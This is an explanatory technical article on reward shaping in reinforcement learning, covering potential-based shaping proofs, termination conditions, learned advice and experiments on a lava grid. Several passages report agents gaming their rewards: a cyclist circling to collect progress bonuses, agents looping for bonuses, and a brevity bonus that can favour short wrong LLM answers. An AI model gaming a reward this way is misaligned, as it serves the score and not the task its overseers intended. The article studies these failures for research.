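# Reward Shaping and Its Effect on the Safety and Robustness of Learned Policies

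## Rewards, policies and what shaping adds

Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to a task so that a reinforcement learning agent learns the task faster or learns to do it differently. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, which is a number that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers use these methods to train robots, game players, driving software and language models. Whoever sets the reward decides what the training will favour, so an extra reward meant only as a hint can change what counts as success. It can also change how much damage the agent does before it becomes competent.

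### A grid with a goal and a strip of lava

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on a small navigation task that illustrates the basic terms. The agent starts near one corner of a 9 × 9 grid, the goal lies near the opposite corner, and a line of lava with a single gap runs between them. The agent receives a reward for reaching the goal. The attempt ends with no reward if the agent steps into the lava or runs out of time after 324 steps. Each attempt is called an episode, and the program generates a new map for each one.

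A state is a full description of the situation, which here means the map, the agent's cell and the direction it faces. An action is a move the agent can make, such as turning left or stepping forward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. States, actions, rewards and the rules that determine the next state together form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task reward is the reward that defines the task, before anything is added. In this study it was a little under 1 and fell with the number of steps taken, but using a flat 1 at the goal keeps the arithmetic simple.

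The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a route of 15 actions to the goal has a return of 0.99¹⁴, about 0.87, and a route of 40 actions about 0.68, so discounting favours reaching the goal sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the choice of γ with a corridor of three cells that has an exit at each end, only one of which gives a reward. If γ is 0, only the cell next to the rewarded exit has any value, because nothing beyond the next step counts. If γ is 1, an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can walk the wrong way, turn round and still collect the full reward. If γ is 0.9, stepping towards the rewarded exit is worth 0.9 and stepping away from it about 0.73.

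Those last figures are values. The value function V(s) of a policy is the return to expect when starting in state s and following that policy; the Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. Several policies may tie for this position, but they all share one value function, V*, which satisfies Bellman's optimality equation:

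V*(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. On the grid, V* is 1 in a state one action from the goal, 0.99 two actions away, and so on back to the start. A policy that always moves to the state with the highest value takes a shortest route through the gap.

The task reward contains no penalty for lava. An agent that steps into it loses only the return it would otherwise have earned. That loss is enough to deter an optimal policy, but it doesn't deter an agent that has never reached the goal, because dying on the third step and spinning on the spot for 324 steps both give a return of 0.

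### Why a reward at the goal makes learning slow

Researchers call a reward sparse when it is zero in almost every state. A learning algorithm improves a policy by finding out which actions led to more reward than others, so a run of zeros gives it nothing to compare. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how an agent without any reward signal cannot update its parameters and acts at random until it happens on a reward. If a task offers two actions at each step and only one is ever right, a random agent gets through ten steps about once in a thousand attempts, and through twenty about once in a million. Reaching the goal is easier in a grid, because many routes lead there and most wrong turns, other than a step into lava, are reversible.

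Random deviations from the current best guess are still the most common way to explore. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this dithering and argues for deliberately taking actions that bring no immediate reward or information but lead to places where the agent can learn something. Exploration is similarly difficult for language models, which often receive one score for a whole answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning.

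Shaping attacks the problem from the other side and fills in the zeros. The designer adds a shaping reward F to the task reward r, and the agent learns from the sum:

r′ = r + F

On the grid, F might be a small bonus for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the agent trains on the sum of F and the task reward but is still judged on the task reward alone. A theory of shaping therefore has to settle whether a solution to the altered task still solves the original one, and whether the altered task is any easier. Theorists have good answers to the first question but only partial answers to the second, so an addition can be provably harmless without making the task easier.

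Penalising each step can speed up learning, but too large a penalty can make an unsafe policy optimal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) reports that many different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour but that agents learn some of them faster, and that penalising every step gave faster learning than rewarding the goal. The experiments used small tasks and Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the Q-function directly. Suppose a goal worth 1 is twelve steps away, lava is three steps away, and each step incurs a penalty of c. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns 1 − 12c and walking into the lava returns −3c. The goal is the better destination as long as c is below 1/9. With a larger penalty, the best policy is to walk into the lava because this stops the losses sooner.

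### Faster learning or different behaviour

Some designers add rewards so that the agent learns the already optimal policy faster. Others add them to change which policy is optimal, for example so that the agent stays two cells away from lava even though the detour takes longer. This second use is reward augmentation, and it fails if the original policy remains optimal. *ROSARL* (2023) contrasts shaping that speeds up learning of the same optimal policy with its own aim, which is to find end-of-episode rewards that minimise undesirable behaviour whatever the original optimal policy was.

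In practice designers often leave it unclear which of the two they are doing. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications that trained driving software by reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 of them rewarded the outcomes of good driving and also rules of thumb for it, such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes and steering straight at all times. The count rests on judgement because the boundary is hard to draw when nobody has written down the true objective, and Knox and colleagues criticise this lack of clarity. They looked closely at eight of the 13, and none separated the shaping reward from the task reward or discussed policy invariance, the property that adding the shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

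This confusion can make driving less safe. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The penalty may well speed up learning, so the designer sees an improvement and misses that the best performance the agent can reach has dropped. Designing the reward by trial and error makes this drop harder to notice. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by hand until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues accept this practice if the designer has declared the reward to be shaping, or if watching the agent has taught the designer something about the task itself. Otherwise, the designer is changing the task to suit the learner.

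Collision penalties are the most serious case. Knox and colleagues could compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car left parked for nine of the reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. The usual defence of a light penalty is that a heavier one would teach a half-trained agent never to move. That is a fair point about learning speed, but it should not determine how many collisions are acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training with a lighter one and raising it to the true level as the driving improves.

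Recent work on language models also conflates the purposes of shaping. Yang and colleagues describe it as a way to accelerate learning or bias the agent towards desired behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy", but list response length, format and style among its targets. If the bonus for brevity is large enough, a short wrong answer earns more reward than a long correct one.

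### Optimal policies and learned policies

Most theorems about shaping concern optimal policies, while experiments measure learned ones. The decision process and the discount factor determine the set of optimal policies, whether or not any algorithm finds one. A learned policy is the one an algorithm had reached when training stopped, so it also depends on the algorithm, the network, the training budget and the random numbers used.

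Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, measured how far learned policies were from the optimal policy in a trading game. A broker in the game chooses how fast to buy or sell, and earlier work had derived a formula for the best action in every state. They checked that the reward matched the broker's real payoff, then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They ran each configuration five times, for four million steps per run. In a simplified game without random client orders, one type of network came fairly close to the formula, with a typical error of about 5.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. When the game included random orders, the agents stayed inaccurate.

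The reward was correct, so it could not be the cause. Lack of network capacity was also unlikely to be the cause, because the same kinds of network reproduced the right actions well when Wong and Campajola trained them directly on those actions. This test covered only the simplified game, however. The problem seemed to be the critic, the part of PPO that estimates values, which did not reliably rank nearby actions. A shaping reward of a type proven to preserve the optimal policy brought no reliable improvement.

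Learned policies also differ from one run to the next. Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning experiments often vary so much that it is hard to draw valid conclusions, so a single agent that stays out of the lava is weak evidence about the reward that trained it. An agent may also behave well under a reward whose optimum is dangerous because training has not yet reached that optimum. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the trial agents they used to tune the reward. The final agent could then reach a dangerous optimum that the trial agents did not.

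### Three questions about safety

To judge whether a shaping reward is safe, a designer has to ask whether it keeps the intended optimum, whether the agent is safe while it is learning, and whether the trained policy stays safe when conditions change. The answers can differ for the same reward.

On the grid, a step penalty above 1/9 makes the wrong policy optimal. Safety during training can be measured by how many times the agent enters the lava before it learns the way. Those entries do no damage in a simulator, but each might wreck a physical machine. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that an unchanged optimal policy does not mean the agent will avoid dangerous states during learning. The grid also illustrates a robustness problem. The shortest route passes through a gap beside lava, which is harmless as long as every step lands where it should, but on a slippery floor an agent following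 the same policy would sometimes slide in. The slippery grid is a different decision process with its own optimum, so a proof about the dry grid does not carry over. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, trace many such failures to people writing rewards with certain training scenarios in mind. The same reward can produce unwanted behaviour in other situations, such as on a type of terrain they had not thought of.

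Bahrpeyma also asks for separate reporting of three notions of safety. Only one, objective safety, is close to the questions above. It concerns whether shaping preserves the intended optimum, or the intended equilibrium when several agents learn together. For reward augmentation, the intended optimum is the new one, and the test is whether the designer got the policy they intended.

Optimisation stability is whether learning remains numerically and statistically steady while the shaping reward changes during training. It differs from training safety, because a perfectly stable run can send the agent into the lava thousands of times before it learns a good policy, and an unstable run may do no harm if the agent hardly moves.

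Distributional robustness, in Bahrpeyma's sense, is about whether the source of the shaping reward, such as a model trained on human judgements, stays accurate in the states and actions that the policy reaches as it changes. Robustness of the trained policy is about how the policy behaves later, when the environment differs from training and the shaping reward may no longer be in use. For example, a distance to the goal computed from the true map is accurate everywhere on the grid, but the policy it helped to train can still slide into the lava when the floor is wet.

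Knox and colleagues note that papers on shaping use "safe" to mean that the added reward is guaranteed not to harm learning, rather than in the everyday sense of avoiding harm to people or property. Even the technical sense assumes a known task reward. Bahrpeyma observes that when developers train a language model against a learned model of human preferences, there is no separate task reward whose optimum the training could preserve. Safety then depends on how well the preference model still matches what people want as the policy moves away from the examples used to train the preference model.

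## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

When designers know the task reward, they can add one form of shaping reward that never changes which policies are optimal, even if the hint behind it is poor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form. According to Bahrpeyma, the failure that prompted their work involved a simulated cyclist that earned a reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. The remedy is to subtract reward when the agent leaves a promising state as well as add it when the agent arrives.

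### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. On a grid, cells nearer the goal might have a higher potential. The shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem compares two decision processes with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor. The first uses the task reward, and the second adds F to it. Any policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. The potential can be almost any function of the state, and Ng and colleagues gave methods for building one from distances or subgoals.

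To see why this works, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same power of γ, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the sum telescopes. If the last term is zero, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

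The same sum can begin in any state s with any first action a. For every policy, therefore,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q′ is the Q-function of the shaped task. The amount subtracted does not depend on the action, so the best action stays the best and the gaps between actions stay the same.

Bellman's equation gives the same result for the optimal values. The optimal Q-function satisfies Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

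Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, and Q* − Φ solves it. When γ is below 1 and the rewards and potentials are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reached the result by counting visits to states instead. For any policy, the discounted number of visits to a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted number of later arrivals. The shaping reward added when the agent enters a state therefore cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, except for the potential of the states where it starts.

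### An unsafe shortcut stays optimal

A small example shows what the theorem means for safety. An agent starts in state A and can reach the goal through B and C. Entering the goal gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The agent can also step straight from A to C, but this shortcut crosses a walkway that people use, and the task reward does not penalize crossing it. The discount factor is 0.9 and the potentials are Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2, Φ(C) = 3 and Φ(goal) = 0.

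| Path | Shaping rewards in order | Discounted shaping sum | Task return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C-goal | 0.8, 0.7, −3 | −1 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| A-B-A-B-C-goal | 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, 0.7, −3 | −1 | 6.56 | 5.56 |
| A-C-goal | 1.7, −3 | −1 | 9.00 | 8.00 |

On the direct path, for instance, the sum is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 3 = −1. The dawdling agent gains 0.8 twice for stepping from A to B but loses 1.1 for stepping back, and its sum is also −1. The shortcut remains the best path after shaping, by the same margin as before. The theorem applies whether the best policy is safe or unsafe.

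No choice of potential can change this. Suppose the designer tries to deter the agent from the shortcut by giving C a potential of −100. The step from A to C then gives a reward of −91, but the step from C to the goal gives 100, or 90 after discounting, so the total is still −1.

A better potential can even discourage the safe path sooner. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) proved that if Φ equals the optimal value function V*, every optimal action has an average shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. The agent then learns of each mistake immediately, which Zou and colleagues call optimal for learning efficiency. In the example, V* is 9 at A, 9 at B and 10 at C. With these values as potentials, taking the shortcut gives a shaped reward of 0 and stepping to B gives −0.9. This potential penalises the first step of the safer route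 because the task reward ranks that route lower. In practice, designers do not know V* before solving the task, so they use rough estimates.

### Why other forms can go wrong

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, any other transformation may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process). The converse is about all possible tasks at once, so another kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular task.

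Suppose the designer of the A-B-C task drops the potentials and gives the agent a bonus of 1 each time it enters B, with no penalty for leaving. The path through B now returns 8.1 + 1 = 9.1 and the shortcut still returns 9, so the safer path becomes optimal. If the goal is worth only 1, however, the same bonus makes it better for the agent never to reach the goal. Shuttling between A and B forever returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, while walking through B to the goal returns 1.81. Nobody can tell from the bonus alone which of these will happen. A potential leaves the optimum unchanged whatever the transitions and task reward are, so the designer doesn't need to know them. For the same reason, a designer who wants to move the optimum away from the shortcut has to use something other than a potential.

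Other forms of shaping reward can also leave the best policy unchanged under further assumptions. Grześ gives the example of a task that never ends, with a shaping reward whose average is the same for every action in every state. To check this condition, the designer has to know the transition probabilities, and a reward that meets it under one set of probabilities can fail to meet it under another.

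Small departures from the formula matter too. If the designer leaves out γ and gives a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an agent that goes from A to B and back gains 1 and then loses only 0.9 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.1 per trip. With the correct formula, the agent loses 0.19 on the same trip. If the potentials were all negative, the trip would have a positive shaping sum even with the correct formula. Bahrpeyma points out that single steps around a cycle can carry positive shaping rewards and that the guarantee concerns the total over the whole trajectory, which no policy can raise by looping.

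### Where an episode ends

The proof requires the last term of the sum, γᴺΦ(s_N), to be zero or at least the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the term goes to zero as γᴺ shrinks, provided the potential is bounded. An unbounded potential can grow as fast as γᴺ shrinks. For example, the states could be an endless row of cells numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., with Φ(n) = 1/γⁿ. An agent that keeps walking to the next cell receives a shaping reward of 0 at every step. An agent that stays in cell 0 receives −(1 − γ) at every step, for a discounted total of −1, so the shaping favours walking even if the task reward doesn't. With a finite number of states, every potential is bounded, so this problem cannot arise.

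Tasks that end need a separate condition, which Grześ explains with an example. An agent is in a state with potential 0, next to two goals. The first goal has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for reaching the first goal and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. It prefers the first goal, despite its task reward of 0, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

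Setting the potential of the final state to zero solves the problem. The shaping reward for the final step then cancels whatever the agent has gained by moving to higher potentials, as the −3 does in the example above, or lost by moving to lower ones. Without discounting, giving all final states the same potential also works. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero, which does not help because the designer could have put the same mismatch into the states just before the goals.

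The condition applies to every way an episode can end, including death in the lava. If the potentials are negative, the agent gets a positive shaping reward for moving to a final potential of zero. A half-trained agent may therefore learn to die, even though its optimal policy has not changed.

Time limits are easier to overlook. Grześ treats the state in which time runs out as a final state for that episode, even if the agent passes through it in other episodes. If the program leaves that state's potential unchanged, the return is off by γᴺΦ(s_N). On the lava grid, with its limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the factor γᴺ is about 0.04, so potentials between 0 and 1 distort the return by at most 0.04. With a limit of 50 steps, the factor is about 0.6, and the agent could get a higher return by waiting in a high-potential cell than by finishing the task.

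The right correction depends on how the algorithm treats a timeout. Grześ's rule applies when rewards after the cutoff don't count. Some algorithms instead add the critic's estimate of what the agent would have earned had the episode continued. A critic trained on shaped rewards learns V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), so the leftover potential cancels. The final state should then keep its usual potential, because setting it to zero would introduce an error.

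When several agents learn together, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, but Grześ shows that a non-zero final potential can add one. In a two-step game, the agents can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10, and no equilibrium leads to −10. Adding a large enough potential to the −10 outcome creates an equilibrium that leads there.

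### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), worked out what a potential does during learning. Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state. After every step it corrects one entry by a fraction α of the error:

error = reward + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards, and the other starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives only the task reward. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their tables.

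Suppose Q₀ is 0 everywhere, α is 0.5, and the agent moves from A to B in the example above. The shaped learner's error is 0.8, all from the shaping reward, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.4. The unshaped learner starts with 1 at A and 2 at B, so its error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and its estimate rises from 1 to 1.4. The two estimates still differ by 1, the potential of A. Wiewiora proved by induction that this difference persists through every later update.

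The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between estimates within a state. The greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, does this, and so do the usual ways of adding random exploration to it. For such learners, a potential is equivalent to a set of initial estimates. Experience gradually overwrites these estimates, so a bad potential can slow learning without changing the policy that the agent eventually reaches.

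For small tables, Wiewiora recommends using the potential as the initial values instead of changing the reward. Because the two methods are equivalent, a badly chosen potential carries the same risks as badly chosen initial values. When an agent has to find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while values that are too high keep the growth polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

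How much even a perfect potential helps depends on the table's starting values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this on a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V*. The best action in each state then has a shaped value of exactly 0. If the table starts at 0, the best action looks no better than untried actions, even after the agent tries it. If the table starts slightly below 0, the best action's value rises above the rest as soon as the agent takes it.

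Wiewiora's proof of equivalence covers estimates stored in a table, where each update changes a single entry. When a neural network stores the estimates, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence still holds.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for example by basing it on the agent's own value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, noted that the existing proofs assumed a fixed potential, and they extended the guarantee to one that changes. The shaping reward has to use the potential in force when the agent leaves s and the potential in force when it arrives at s′:

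F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

When the agent leaves a state, the shaping reward then subtracts the same potential it added when the agent arrived. The sum telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀), under the same conditions on bounds and final states as before. With several agents, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

The program must use the same potential for a state when the learner arrives and when it leaves. Suppose it adds the reward for arriving at B using the old potential of 2, then raises the potential and subtracts 5 when the learner leaves. The path through B loses an extra 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the shortcut from A to C loses nothing. Such mismatches can occur when an algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them again later. Bahrpeyma explains that the proof fails if the program updates the arrival term of a stored step but not the departure term. Recomputing both terms with the current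 potential restores the correct form. But the learner is then solving a new fixed-potential problem after each update, and the theorem does not cover how well it learns under those conditions.

The guarantee is also weaker when the potential depends on the learner. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, it is enough to treat time as part of the state. If it depends on the agent's value estimates or current policy, the decision process has to include those as well. Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in this enlarged process does not imply that shaping preserves the original task's optimal policies.

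### Turning advice into a potential

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to score states. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action, so that an adviser could give "move right" a higher potential than "move left". Shaping changes the Q-function from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Because the amount subtracted differs between actions, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

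Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to go further and accept any reward function R† as advice. Their method trains a second Q-function, Φ, on the negative of the advice while the agent learns the task. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The shaping reward therefore matches the advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the method shifts the Q-function only by the initial potential Φ₀, so if Φ starts at zero the agent has nothing to add back.

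They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. When they added the bonus directly to the task reward, the agent found a cycle that kept earning the bonus, and it got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. When they converted the same bonus into a changing potential, the agent learned faster than it did without the bonus.

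Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in the argument. The telescoping sum begins when the agent chooses an action, so at time t it subtracts the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions. The conversion formula points to the same problem. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, training on it amounts to adding the advice to the task reward, which the potential was supposed to avoid.

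The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so Behboudian and colleagues tested harmful advice on a 2 × 2 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the adviser gave it 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs the agent did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. When they added Φₜ back before each choice, the agent found the optimal policy. With helpful advice, however, this corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice drives Φ further below zero as training continues, so the amount the agent adds back is more negative than the amount earlier shaping rewards had subtracted. The correction therefore discouraged the actions the adviser recommended.

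Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the negated advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice has no influence on the agent's choices, so it cannot affect the agent's final policy. In the experiments, PIES withstood the harmful advice and sped up learning with helpful advice, both on the larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

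Part of this success depended on knowing how good the advice was. On the 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues chose a fade-out of 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who cannot judge the advice beforehand cannot choose the fade-out this way. PIES also cannot replace a safety rule. If the advice is to stay off the walkway between A and C, an agent that learns the task well will take the shortcut once ξ reaches zero.

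### Correcting a bonus action by action

Most of the evidence that the methods above work comes from small tasks. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. Such bonuses can change the optimal policy. In this game, agents trained with them tend to seek out danger, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

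Earlier methods of converting bonuses into potential-based form preserved the best policy but made the game harder to learn. One method lets the agent collect bonuses throughout the episode, then subtracts them all at the last step, scaled up to offset the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, this can multiply a bonus by about 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues observed penalties of that size, after which the agents stood still and never earned any task reward. Another method subtracts each bonus after a short delay. It avoided the most extreme penalties but still did worse than the raw bonus.

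Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would reverse a judgement based on the task reward. It uses separate critics for the task reward (E) and the bonus (I), and for each action it computes the gap

Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′))

The first bracket is the total value of following the current policy, and the second is the total value of taking this action first, including its bonus F. If the task critic's estimate is lower for the action than for the current policy, but the action's total is at least as high, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action's total is just below the policy's. If the task critic's estimate is at least as high for the action, but the action's total is lower, ADOPS raises the bonus until the totals are equal. Otherwise the bonus stays the same. Suppose the current policy is worth 8 in task reward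 and 2 in bonuses, and an action is worth 7 and 4. The action is worse for the task but has the higher total, 11 against 10, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 1.

This allows shaping rewards that no potential can produce. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles every return and so leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can't come from a potential because its total depends on the agent's actions. The proof needs stronger assumptions than the theorem for a fixed potential, which assumes nothing about the learning algorithm. Forbes and colleagues assume that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing the action in a single state would be clearly better.

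Forbes and colleagues trained agents with PPO, using 20 runs for most methods. They adapted PIES so that it faded out the bonus itself. The PIES scores rose at first, then fell as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS finished with scores well above those of PIES. The best version phased the correction in gradually, because the critics are unreliable early in training, and it was the only one with a reported statistically significant gain over the raw bonus (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, because it comes from a single game and several variants were tested. ADOPS also depends on the task critic throughout training. If the critic's estimate of a good action is too low, the correction can remove the bonus that would have led the agent to try it.

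### Potentials from vision-language models

Researchers now also use AI models to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies this approach to simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer. A small vision-language model receives a text description of the goal and pairs of images from the robot's attempts, and picks the image in each pair that looks closer to success. Müller and Kudenko train a second model on these choices to score each image, and use the score as the potential.

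They apply the theorem's conditions explicitly. The potential is zero in every final state and stays below 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the last step always has a positive shaped reward, and the agent still has an immediate incentive to finish. The program recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer whenever the scoring model improves.

Using the score as a potential matters here because vision-language models make mistakes. Earlier work used the model's score as the reward itself, so a systematic error could change which behaviour was best. Müller and Kudenko argue that in a potential the same error only slows learning, which lets them use smaller and cheaper models. For optimal policies this follows from the theorem, but a misleading score can still leave a robot with a worse policy if training stops early.

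## Why the same best policy can be learned differently

Two training runs with the same optimal policy can still progress very differently. The invariance theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

### What the algorithm responds to

PPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, does not compare the returns of complete episodes. It collects a short stretch of experience and checks after each step how far the outcome differed from the critic's estimate:

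δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

PPO judges an action by adding up these errors from that step onwards, giving later errors less weight. With common settings, the weight halves about every 11 steps, so an error on the next step counts roughly twenty times as much as one 50 steps away.

A potential would have no effect on these errors if the critic already knew about it. The values in the shaped task are V(s) − Φ(s). Putting them into the formula, together with the shaping reward, gives

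r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The potentials cancel once the critic has learned them, so the shaping affects PPO only while the critic is still wrong about the potential. A new critic predicts values near zero everywhere, so at first the agent responds to the raw shaping reward at each step.

Many programs also divide every reward by a running estimate of how widely returns vary. Shaping changes that estimate, which changes the scale of the task reward the network receives. Training also stops at a preset limit, whether or not these early effects have worn off.

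### A reward for stepping into lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects on the 9 × 9 lava grid and on a second grid with a wall in place of the lava. They trained PPO agents in 160 runs of three million steps each, with ten random seeds per condition. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 window of nearby cells. The learning settings stayed the same, and only the reward changed.

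The experiment compared two potentials with the plain task reward. The straight-line potential is Φ = −d/D, where d is the direct distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start. The shortest-path potential is Φ = −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest route around walls and lava and B is its length at the start. Both run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The program calculated them from the full map, which the agent could not see. It set the potential to zero whenever an episode ended at the goal or in lava, as the theorem requires.

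With negative potentials, this rule rewards dying, and on the grid the reward is large. A step from s into lava gives a shaping reward of

F = γ × 0 − Φ(s) = d/D

Halfway along the path, that is 0.5. The best possible step towards the goal shortens the distance by 1 and gives

F = −γ(d − 1)/D + d/D = (γ + (1 − γ)d)/D

With D = √72 (about 8.5), this comes to 0.12. The agent receives about four times as much reward for stepping into the lava as for stepping towards the goal.

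The lava is still never the best choice. From the halfway point, every path that ends in lava or at the goal has a discounted shaping sum of 0.5, and only the goal adds the task reward. Dying gives the agent all at once the shaping reward it would otherwise have collected in small amounts. But an agent that has never reached the goal has never received the task reward. Suppose it wanders for 100 steps and ends up as far from the goal as before. Its discounted shaping sum is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 0.32, so the lava is the best outcome it has experienced. Without shaping, both outcomes would be worth 0.

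The incentive fades as the critic learns, because a step into lava no longer looks better than expected once the critic values the halfway cell at 0.5 or more. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore predicted extra deaths early in training, and found them. Over the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the 5 × 5 view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

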